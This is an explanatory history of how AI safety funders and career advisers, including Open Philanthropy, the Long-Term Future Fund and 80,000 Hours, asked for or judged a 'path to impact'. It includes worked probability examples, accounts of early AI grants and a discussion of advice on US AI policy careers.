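# How AI safety funders and career advisers asked for a path to impact, and what it changed

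## What a path to impact is, and who asked for one

A path to impact is the chain of steps through which an activity is expected to reduce a risk. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing great harm, the risk is usually a catastrophe in which people misuse a powerful AI system on a large scale or lose control of one. Funders and career advisers in the field have used the idea since the 2010s to decide which projects to fund and which jobs to recommend. Some of them call it a "theory of change" or "theory of impact".

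Five bodies matter most in this history: Open Philanthropy (since November 2025, Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund, 80,000 Hours, the FTX Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All developed in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out through evidence and argument how to do the most good. They did not all ask for the same thing, and the effects of asking for a path to impact are easy to overstate. What did each body require? Which people and projects did the requirement favour? Did any of it move people into policy work who would not have gone there anyway?

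### A retraining grant, step by step

*Theory of change*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, divides the chain from a project to its impact into what the project does, the direct result, the intermediate outcomes and the impact. In its malaria example, a charity hands out bednets; families then have nets; they sleep under them and fewer catch malaria; and fewer people die. The writer of such a chain should work backwards from the impact and ask how each step might fail. The chain should also show reviewers who acts at each step and how confident the writer is.

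Suppose a software engineer asks a fund for six months' living costs to retrain for AI safety research, which funders call an upskilling grant. The chances below are invented, and each assumes the previous step succeeded.

| Step | Who has to act | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the six months | The engineer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Finds a post in the field | An employer | 0.4 | 0.36 |
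| Does useful work there | The engineer and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| An AI company adopts the work | The company | 0.2 | 0.036 |

The product, 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, is 0.036, or about one chance in 28, so success is unlikely even though no single step looks hopeless. The result also changes a lot with the estimates. Somebody more hopeful might put the four chances at 0.95, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 and get 0.16, while a sceptic might put them at 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05 and get 0.0024. The first result is more than sixty times the second, and it would be hard to show that either person is being unreasonable. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students planning a thesis, warns against chains like this, in which every step rests on a very uncertain assumption, and suggests looking for a more reliable route.

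A grant can be worth making even when this product is small. Many funders in this field reason by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that the work, if adopted, would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, and 3.6 per cent of 8,000 is 288, for a grant of half a year's living costs. Funders use similar arithmetic to justify hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that are likely to fail because a few large successes should make up for the failures. The result depends more on the assumed one-in-a-million reduction than on any figure in the table, and nobody can measure that reduction.

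This estimate needs two corrections, one lowering it and one raising it. First, the engineer might have found a post without any grant. If the chance of that was 0.12, the chance of the same result without the grant was 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.012. Subtracting this leaves 0.024 as the grant's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Second, the table follows only one route. An engineer who never finds a post might still produce something useful as an independent researcher, supported by grants and working outside any company or university, and a full estimate would include that.

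### Technical AI safety and AI governance

The last row includes the company because the engineer retrained for technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend and on detecting when they do not. AI governance and policy is work on the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how AI is built and used. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* similarly separates research to make systems trustworthy and controllable from frameworks for managing their development. The two fields overlap in places. For example, tests of what a model can do are technical work, but a regulator may need them before it can write a rule.

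The practical difference for a path to impact is who has to adopt the work. A policy researcher needs a minister, a legislature or a regulator to act, often several in turn. The EA Forum entry lists "government introduces and enforces regulation" as a typical mistake because it combines two large outcomes in one step. Splitting the last row of the table that way, with a 0.2 chance that a legislature passes the rule and a 0.5 chance that an agency then enforces it, halves the product to 0.018. The benefit may also be larger, because a law can bind every company at once, but again, nobody can measure it.

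In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research comes from people gaining expertise, credibility and connections, and being in position when a decision comes up, rather than from the written product. Dafoe was arguing for investment in the field, and this is a personal estimate with no data behind it. If it is even roughly right, an applicant whose path to impact includes only a report and the officials who will read it has left out most of the case for the grant.

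### Four kinds of demand

"They asked for a path to impact" can mean several things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

A funder may require a written statement of a project's path to impact. *Grant applications and grand narratives*, a 2023 essay by someone who had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a smaller programme, Lightspeed Grants, reports that all three application forms included a question about the project's effect on the world.

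Reviewers may judge a proposal by its path to impact, whether or not the application form asks for one. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, reviewers were to consider whether a project had "a plausible strategy" for reducing catastrophic risk, alongside the applicant's track record, judgment and budget.

Sometimes an adviser recommends a path, and the person who takes it doesn't have to write anything. For example, 80,000 Hours publishes reviews of careers it thinks are valuable, including AI governance and technical safety research. The adviser has already done the reasoning about impact, and the reader decides whether to believe it.

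Finally, applicants may sense an unwritten expectation. The 2023 essayist felt that applicants were supposed to answer the question on the forms with "a grand narrative", even for a project like nutrition tests for vegans. Dafoe had noticed a similar pressure on academics, whose grant incentives reward "a compelling, concrete, narrative" about their research.

Requirements, unwritten expectations and recommendations can work differently in practice. A fund can require a statement that its reviewers barely read, so the statement has no effect on who gets funded. An unwritten expectation can discourage people from applying without leaving any trace in a grants database. And somebody who went into government after reading a career review did so on an adviser's recommendation, without any funder having to require it.

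### Why the answers are hard to check

Funders can learn fairly quickly whether some charitable work has succeeded. Coefficient Giving (2025), in the announcement of its new name, gives the example of lead poisoning in Bangladesh. A 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric, the food-safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 per cent. A funder who had predicted those steps could check whether the prediction was accurate.

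Nobody can measure how much a body of research reduces the risk of a catastrophe from AI. The catastrophe may be years away, and by then hundreds of other things will have influenced whether it happens. It also happens at most once. If the research lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, the world most likely survives either way, so its survival wouldn't show whether the research helped. Telling a 9 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one would take thousands of repetitions.

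Funders get feedback only on the early steps of the chain. A fund can check whether the engineer finished the six months and found a post, and it can count papers and citations. Those are worth knowing, but a project can do well on all of them and have no effect on the risk, or make it worse. Coefficient Giving writes that philanthropy has poor feedback loops, and that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating where the final goal is very hard to measure, such as reducing the risk of a bioterrorist catastrophe. In those areas it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another.

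Dafoe argued more bluntly that any attempt to write a plan for the international control of AI many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". He drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining and personalities that no early plan could have included. Dafoe still thought planning was worthwhile because it makes the planner more competent. On that view, a reviewer can learn something from a written path to impact about how the applicant thinks, but rather little about what will happen.

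### The five bodies

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has given more than $4 billion since 2014, most of it Tuna and Moskovitz's money. It began making AI safety grants in 2015.

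The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. It was one of the EA Funds, which pool donations and let expert managers choose the grants, and it specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million by the time its managers closed it in August 2026. EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund.

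80,000 Hours, which began in Oxford in 2011, gives career advice through articles, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one conversations, all free and funded by donors. Its *Our donors* reports about £45 million in donations up to January 2026. Coefficient Giving has given over £20 million of this, and no other listed donor has given more than £2 million.

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It announced that it would give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, it had made about $100 million in grants when FTX collapsed in November and the fund closed.

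The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million originally from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. It calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then make the grants. Tallinn has remained its central donor. Moskovitz joined as a funder in its main 2026 round, which allocated $63.64 million.

### Shared money and shared staff

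These bodies did not judge applicants independently of one another, and the Long-Term Future Fund is the clearest case. In August 2023, EA Funds disclosed that over the previous year Open Philanthropy had provided a substantial share of the fund's budget and all of EA Funds' own operating budget of about $700,000 a year. Asya Bergal became the fund's chair in February 2021, joined Open Philanthropy that April, and held both roles for more than two years. Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and met its director regularly.

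The Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy influenced each other. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) wrote that reading open applications had shown her what there was to fund, which helped in her Open Philanthropy job, and that she had pushed her team there to move faster on grants. This doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy dictated the fund's choices. The fund's managers disagreed among themselves about which lines of technical research were promising, and Zabel credited them with finding worthwhile projects that Open Philanthropy had never come across. But if both funders favoured the same kind of applicant, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate judgments would be.

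The 2023 announcement was meant to make EA Funds more independent of Open Philanthropy. The chair would step down, and Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. EA Funds expected about $120,000 a month from the public, which the match would raise to $360,000. Open Philanthropy would still provide two-thirds of that total, but the amount it gave would now depend on how much other donors gave.

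Smaller sums link the rest. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report *May 2021* (2021), the managers mention applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million. 80,000 Hours lists the Long-Term Future Fund, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried among its donors. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its lead, Caleb Parikh, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that up to three-quarters of the remaining money would go out mainly through Lightcone Commons. This new joint round uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's allocation method, and its funders include Tallinn and Moskovitz.

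## 2014–2018: Open Philanthropy defends grants that cannot be fully justified in writing

In its first years, Open Philanthropy seldom asked applicants to write down a path to impact. Its staff wrote the case for each grant themselves, using conversations with the grantee and the grantee's existing documents. Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder and executive director, argued in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3* (2015) that Open Philanthropy should learn to write these cases itself, because their purpose was to judge grants by its own values and strategies. Karnofsky also had experience as a grantee through GiveWell, which received money from the Hewlett Foundation. Hewlett generally asked GiveWell to set quantifiable goals each year and report on the previous year's.

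### The argument for long shots

In *Hits-based giving*, an essay dated 4 April 2016, Karnofsky defended Open Philanthropy's willingness to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. He began by comparing two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Karnofsky considered the grants equally promising because they had the same expected value.

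That comparison gives no reason to prefer the long shot. The preference depends on the premise behind hits-based giving, that a few successes outweigh the many failures. Karnofsky presented this as a suspicion and supported it mainly with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, which by one account saved over a billion people from starvation. According to a history of the contraceptive pill, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on it. Conservative donors in the United States backed long-term legal projects whose success nobody could predict, and changed how the legal profession works. Karnofsky added that venture capital already relies on a few large successes, and that philanthropists, unlike companies and governments, don't have to make a profit or satisfy a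 wide public.

The historical cases show that hits happen, but not how many failures a funder has to pay for to get one, and the calculation depends on that ratio. Karnofsky acknowledged the risk of survivorship bias in a footnote, and replied that each of these donors would probably have appeared beforehand on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. This partly answers the worry that the examples pick out lucky donors. It is a weaker answer to the worry that they pick out lucky projects, because one prominent donor may fund hundreds of projects.

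### What Open Philanthropy would not require

Karnofsky then asked which ordinary rules of good giving would have discouraged something like the Green Revolution, and set those rules aside. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, because evidence is expensive and tends to exist for work that others have already funded. It would not look for a high probability of success, since nobody can justify one without strong evidence. It would listen to experts without deferring to them, although Karnofsky thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed. It would also accept controversy, overlapping friendships and the appearance of being overconfident and underinformed.

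Open Philanthropy did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Karnofsky feared that staff would anticipate the public explanation and avoid any grant whose case was complicated or rested on scattered information. This would push Open Philanthropy towards issues that are easy to explain to outsiders, which probably have plenty of supporters already. His example was macroeconomic stabilisation policy, which is enormously important but so esoteric that parts of it remain neglected. Karnofsky was discussing the funder's own public explanations, and he did not argue in the essay about what an application form should ask.

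Instead of following these rules, Karnofsky wanted staff to judge how important, neglected and tractable a problem was, and to consider a project's best and worst plausible results. He thought they should know the field deeply or have a trusted relationship with someone who did. He wanted few people involved in each decision, because a compromise among many is usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. He also thought strong leaders should get money with few conditions, and that staff should hesitate to fund a project when another funder looked like a natural fit.

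Karnofsky also described an ideal grant, in which a staff member with deep knowledge is very excited about somebody whose approach few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange at first, but when Karnofsky asks about ways it could fail and gaps in the argument, the staff member has already thought about them. Karnofsky is therefore examining the path to impact in a conversation, where he can ask follow-up questions. He still required that someone be able to reason about how the grant would work, but no longer required proof or a case that would persuade the public.

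### The internal case

Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process, described in *Our Grantmaking So Far* what that reasoning had to cover. The staff member investigating a grant began by asking why Open Philanthropy should make it, how it fit the needs of the field, what the grantee could do with different amounts of money, who else might fund it, what Open Philanthropy would expect or hope for, and what could go wrong. The investigator then needed approval to express "strong interest", so that grantees didn't spend weeks on a proposal nobody wanted. Recommending the money required a second approval from senior staff.

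By March 2017 a formal template had replaced the list, and Open Philanthropy had adopted a "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking. For up to 40 per cent, it was enough that they could easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. The last 10 per cent did not have to pass either test and went through a much shorter process, with basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy.

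Programme officers at Open Philanthropy once wrote a single document for both colleagues and the public. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016), Karnofsky announced that other staff now wrote the public version and that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. This was partly because of the time involved. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced AI, and they still gave only a broad outline of the reasoning. According to a later description of Open Philanthropy's process, the investigator still submits an internal write-up explaining the case for the project, typically without any input from the grantee at that stage. Staff may therefore have worked out a path to impact even when the public entry for a grant gives only a date, an amount and a recipient.

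### The early AI grants

Open Philanthropy did base its first large AI grant on written applications, but another organisation had requested them. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, issued a request for proposals using $6 million from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 applicants responded. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff and an adviser reviewed first-round applications, concluded that good ones would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. The competition supported 37 projects. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to be confident about which research would matter, so it valued the range of approaches and the effect on a new field as well as the individual projects.

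In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI grants. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky listed $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, $2.4 million to a machine learning institute in Montreal, and about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He added that there was no tangible impact to point to yet.

Open Philanthropy investigated the smallest grant on that list, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), most thoroughly. MIRI did mathematical research on how to design reliable AI systems. It submitted five papers and results, which Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed. One programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised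 graduate student might produce in one to three years, and tentatively judged that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but still recommended $500,000. It reasoned that the reviewers might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on the problem for many years while few others did. MIRI might also draw more technical people into the field, and it had done good before in ways that would have been hard to predict. The 2016 page is a good example of reasoning without proof. The central step in MIRI's path to impact had failed a serious review, and Open Philanthropy based the grant on other routes to impact and on doubt about the review. In 2017 it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years.

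The largest of these grants began when OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed to recommend $30 million over three years, with Karnofsky joining OpenAI's board and overseeing its safety and governance work with one other member. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017) argued that if AI that transformed society arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A close partner could encourage safety research and policy analysis there, and make such work more respectable elsewhere. Open Philanthropy gave no probability for any step in this argument, and wrote that explaining in full why the grant was so large would be "prohibitively difficult". It did list what it would check afterwards, including whether the partnership had changed anything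 OpenAI did.

Hoffman criticized the grant in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, describing it as buying a board seat. Hoffman thought OpenAI was probably not working on problems relevant to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), in which case its existence drew attention and money away from groups that were, such as MIRI. Because Open Philanthropy had published part of its reasoning, readers could see that the two sides disagreed about whether the danger would arise at the leading laboratories.

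Individuals did apply for the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supports doctoral students in machine learning. For its first class, in 2018, Open Philanthropy chose seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, at a cost of about $1,245,000 over five years. It selected them for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. The criteria did not include a plan for reducing risk, though applicants may still have had to write something about impact. The fellows had "a broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. Several were then working on subjects such as robot learning and poker, where any path to reducing catastrophic risk would have been long.

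### What a written screen does to value

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals costing $1 million each. Ten would each prevent 5,000 deaths, the other 90 would achieve nothing, and nobody knows which are which. Funding them all would prevent 50,000 deaths for $100 million, or 500 per million dollars, as in Karnofsky's example.

Now the funder asks for written cases and backs the more convincing half. If only three of the ten hits are in that half, it prevents 15,000 deaths for $50 million, or 300 per million dollars. Each dollar now does 0.6 times as much good as before. If eight of the ten hits get through, the figure is 800 per million dollars, or 1.6 times as much. In general, the screen multiplies value per dollar by

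P(pass | hit) / P(pass)

where P(pass | hit) is the chance that a future hit passes and P(pass) is the chance that a proposal of any kind does. This follows from Bayes' theorem. The share of hits among all proposals is P(hit), and their share among those that pass is P(hit) × P(pass | hit) / P(pass). In the first case the multiplier is 0.3 / 0.5, which is 0.6. If hits and failures pass equally often, it is 1, and the screen has only used up people's time.

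The dispute over written cases is therefore about whether projects that become hits start with better or worse written cases than projects that fail. Karnofsky's essay gives a reason to expect worse ones. Ideas that easily persuade outsiders have usually been funded already, so the best remaining ideas look odd. But people who have thought hard about how their work might fail should be more likely to succeed and better able to answer questions about it, which is a reason to expect better cases. Each argument can hold for a different screen. Asking whether a case would convince the general public may push the multiplier below 1, while asking whether the applicant understands the weak points, a test Karnofsky's own ideal grant would pass, may push it above 1.

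Requiring written proposals also burdens applicants, which may especially deter those with other options, and a funder can miss a future hit because the applicant withdraws. In the Future of Life Institute's competition, organisers told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. GiveWell suspected that long proposals and small budgets had contributed, but it never got to ask them.

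The formula assumes that money is the scarce resource, but in 2015 Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy's scarcest resource was staff time. A funder with money to spare may care more about total value, and even the favourable screen above cuts the total from 50,000 deaths prevented to 40,000. The formula also assumes that failures have no effect. Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's way of communicating had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. If some failures do harm, a screen that catches them may be worthwhile even if it loses a few hits.

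### Evidence from biology

A funder could measure the multiplier directly only by backing a random sample of the proposals it had rejected and waiting, perhaps for decades. Science funding offers some indirect evidence. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi submitted three projects to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. The reviewers liked two, but unanimously doubted the third and advised him to drop it. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project, which led to his share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

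*Incentives and Creativity*, a 2009 paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, opens with that story and then tests whether it is typical. The final version appeared in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011. The paper compares two ways of funding biology research. NIH grants typically ran for three to five years, paid for a defined project and were hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded "people, not projects", usually for five years with at least one renewal, and let its investigators change direction. Its first review was lenient, and investigators who lost their place still got two years of funding to wind down.

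The study followed 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, along with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who depended mainly on other grants, especially from the NIH. The economists dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group. They then weighted the prize winners to resemble the Hughes scientists on traits such as earlier publications, funding and career stage, and compared how each group's output changed.

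| Outcome | Estimated effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 55% more |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | About 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own worst earlier paper | 35% more |

A funder practising hits-based giving would expect both more hits and more flops. The groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after appointment, so a funder that judged the programme after three years would have seen no benefit.

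The causal claim is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Hughes did not choose scientists at random, and weighting can correct only for differences that the economists could observe. The blog Nintil noted that the Hughes scientists already had 2.28 times as many top-1-per-cent papers as the comparison group before appointment. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, only 16 per cent higher. This comparison is crude, because career totals include the earlier work, but it is a reason to doubt an effect as large as 96 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues also wrote that Hughes investigators did not publish more papers per dollar, and that it was unclear how easily the programme could grow.

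For AI safety, the study supports giving good people freedom once a funder has chosen them, which is close to what the AI Fellowship did. It is much weaker evidence on whether to ask for a written case at the start. Universities nominated the Hughes candidates, a jury examined their records and future plans, and those seeking renewal submitted five papers and a short research proposal before defending their work in person. Many people entering AI safety had no such record, and Karnofsky had warned in 2015 that such people are often very difficult to evaluate reliably. He had also argued that strategy matters more in philanthropy than in business, because an outstanding leader can succeed at something of little value. A reduction in the risk of catastrophe also cannot be measured the way citations can.

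### Accountability, friends and luck

One objection is that nobody can hold such a funder to account. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy could publish the main arguments for and against a decision, the premises it depended on and the process behind it, without trying to convince everyone. He conceded that this would not always give people who didn't already trust Open Philanthropy enough reason to trust it.

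Grantees also faced little formal accountability. In *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, Davis (2018) wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected to review every grant in depth but found limited value in doing so. Staff instead held an informal call with each grantee about every six months. When a grant came up for renewal, the investigator returned to the questions raised at the start and scored the original predictions. This checked the investigator's judgment, but outsiders couldn't see the scores.

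Reliance on friends is harder to defend. The OpenAI page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Karnofsky had argued in the essay that excluding friends would mean losing advice from the people whose judgment seemed best, and that if a few grants produce most of the impact, missing even one could greatly reduce the total. This argument is sound only if friends' ideas are more likely to be hits, which friendship makes particularly hard to judge. Open Philanthropy's safeguards were to disclose relationships to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult staff without such ties. From August 2017 it also stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations, so readers could no longer take them into account.

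The remaining objection is that a funder who expects most grants to fail can excuse any failure as bad luck. Davis answered this by separating an "update", which is news that a grant is doing better or worse than expected, from a "lesson", which changes how staff think about giving. If a grant had a 50 per cent chance of success and failed, there may be nothing to learn. But a programme to bring 150 Haitian farmers to the United States for seasonal work placed only 58, and staff learned that American farms were less interested than they had assumed. Largely for that reason, they did not renew the grant. Checking a step already known to be weak can show that a grant was a bad bet, even when the final result can't. Davis admitted that such clear cases were exceptions, particularly in policy work and in building up new fields.

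Another test is to count hits across many grants, but this is slow. Suppose a good funder's grants succeed 10 per cent of the time and a poor funder's 2 per cent. A single failure is almost equally likely from either, at 90 and 98 per cent. The chance of 20 grants in a row without a hit is 12 per cent for the good funder and 67 per cent for the poor one, so a run that long is some evidence of a poor funder. This works only if people can recognise a hit. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post in the effective altruism community, offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study to answer the question in its title. For grants meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, the researchers would first have to decide what counts as a hit.

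## 2017–2022: 80,000 Hours asks for career options and recommends government policy

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote the case for each grant themselves, and 80,000 Hours took a similar approach to careers. It decided which jobs would do the most to address the largest risks, published its reasoning, and helped selected readers get those jobs. People who wanted its free one-to-one advice had to describe the careers they were considering but did not have to write down a path to impact.

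### What applicants wrote

In 2025, the head of advising at 80,000 Hours wrote that the application asked only two substantive questions: which problem areas applicants thought most pressing, and roughly which career options they were considering. It took about ten minutes to complete. By then 80,000 Hours had turned towards AI, and applicants mainly interested in other areas had to meet a higher standard.

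The adviser Michelle Hutchinson had already described much the same form in December 2019, as quoted in Vaidehi's *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising*. After agreeing to a call, 80,000 Hours sent the person a second document asking what they were naturally most skilled at and what their key uncertainties were. Two years earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), people selected for a call wrote out their plans and their questions for the adviser. A later page, 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, asked applicants for their "current thoughts on career options".

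80,000 Hours came closest to asking about a path to impact during its advising calls. Around 2023, it explained that its preparation document asked people how they defined positive impact, which areas they wanted to work on and which careers appealed to them. If someone had already committed to a cause, the adviser might then ask on the call, "What is your theory of change?" The answer could not affect who got a call, because the person already had one. By 2026, 80,000 Hours also offered an experimental AI adviser that anyone could use without applying.

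The form's two questions cover the start and end of a path to impact, the job and the problem, but not how doing the job would reduce the problem. An adviser reading the form might not be able to tell whether an applicant had thought hard about that or not at all.

80,000 Hours still used the answers to help decide whom to advise. In September 2017, 225 people applied, and it coached 41. It looked for people with a good chance of entering one of its recommended careers, a focus on social impact, and plans it could help with. It later became less selective, and in late 2021 it was speaking to about half of applicants.

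### Where the path came from

In 2017, 80,000 Hours drew up its first explicit list of "priority paths", the careers it most wanted readers to consider. It surveyed leaders in effective altruism, identified what it thought was in short supply for work on its top problems, and considered which careers it could most easily help people enter. The list gave more weight to AI policy, AI strategy and expertise on China. Staff then wrote articles making the case for each path, invited readers to apply for coaching, and introduced the people they coached to others in the field.

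Cullen O'Keefe, a law student already interested in effective altruism, applied for advice that year. O'Keefe had been planning to work on environmental or prison law, or to "earn to give" (take a well-paid job in order to donate). The adviser, Peter McIntyre, suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and then a job offer from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. 80,000 Hours (2019) reported that both it and O'Keefe thought this would have been quite unlikely without its help. The organisation chose the example to show donors what advising could do, so O'Keefe is probably not typical.

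Online research may have mattered even more than one-to-one advising. In notes to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours reported asking 39 people who had made substantial career changes what had been most important. Twenty-one named its online research and 12 named its advising.

In early 2018, key people in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that technical researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten, though it was still unsure, and raised its bar for recommending technical research. Some people it had advised in 2017 were already following the older recommendation, and it was not sure enough of its new advice to suggest that they switch. It noted that a machine learning degree would leave them with good alternatives in AI policy, engineering or earning to give.

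### Brundage's guide: research first

In 2017, 80,000 Hours published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that solving the technical problem of controlling advanced AI might not prevent a disaster, because companies or countries in a race would be tempted to skimp on safety. He estimated that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. The rest concerned nearer-term issues, such as driverless cars and drones.

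The guide gave three reasons to start early: solutions could take a long time to put in place, fewer interests would be entrenched while AI was still weak, and nobody could rule out sudden advances. It divided the work into research, jobs in government and industry, advocacy, and recruiting others. Brundage thought research would probably create more long-term value than advocacy at that stage, because there were few good proposals to advocate for.

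Wiblin (2017), in *The world's desperate need for AI strategists and policy experts*, pressed Brundage on what progress the field had made. Brundage replied that it was still at the stage of high-level principles and that "we don't yet have anything super actionable". As an example of what was missing, Brundage described a deal in which AI developers would get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring. This would give a company that wanted to stay at the frontier a selfish reason to be careful. Brundage stressed that this was not a worked-out plan.

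For people who preferred government to research, the guide recommended gaining experience, rising as high as possible in the executive or legislative branch, and moving when political conditions favoured a different agency. Brundage did not know which office would matter most. The path to impact was therefore missing its last two steps, which decision the official would influence and what the official should want. Leaving these out is reasonable if the important decisions are years away, but it meant nobody could tell for years whether the plan was working.

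### The 2019 case for the US government

Niel Bowerman made a more definite recommendation in 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), after conversations with senior officials, federal employees, congressional staffers, AI researchers and others. The original summary, which 80,000 Hours posted on the EA Forum, comes down to five premises:

1. The US government will probably have a large influence, directly or indirectly, on how people build and use advanced AI.
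2. A race to the bottom on safety is one of the main ways AI could fail to benefit society, and governments could either contribute to such a race or prevent it.
3. Good outcomes are more likely if more thoughtful people in government understand AI and care about its long-term effects.
4. A person who takes this path may have little impact over a whole career, but in some scenarios the work would be so important that its overall value is high.
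5. There is room for hundreds of people to build the relevant expertise.

Bowerman concluded that this might be one of the highest-impact options for a thoughtful American, particularly one who could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. The fourth premise is an expected-value argument with the same form as Karnofsky's defence of grants that will probably fail.

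The first premise is the easiest to support. The article's July 2023 revision cites the government's powers over tax, regulation, competition and contracts, and the military's interest in AI. The third premise is harder to support, because officials who understand AI might prevent a race, but they might also conclude that their country has to win one. Brundage had worried in 2017 that government leadership could make an arms race worse. The argument therefore depends on what the new officials would want as well as how much they know.

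It also depends on whether one official can change anything. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees who spoke to 80,000 Hours could give an example of a large positive effect they had had, such as saving hundreds of millions of dollars. More often, they thought they had done good by stopping policies that would have caused unintended harm. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it could not check these stories, and people tend to believe that their own work matters.

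The 2023 version adds a rough calculation that divides the federal discretionary budget by the number of people at each level, giving about $700,000 a year for each federal employee and $425 million for each of 4,000 political appointees. These figures would need a budget of about $1.7 trillion, but the text puts it at $1.2 trillion, which would give $300 million per appointee. The larger problem, which 80,000 Hours itself pointed out, is that the method counts the same money several times, though an appointee, a manager and a junior official cannot all control it. Many important decisions about AI, such as negotiating an agreement to avoid a race, would also involve little spending.

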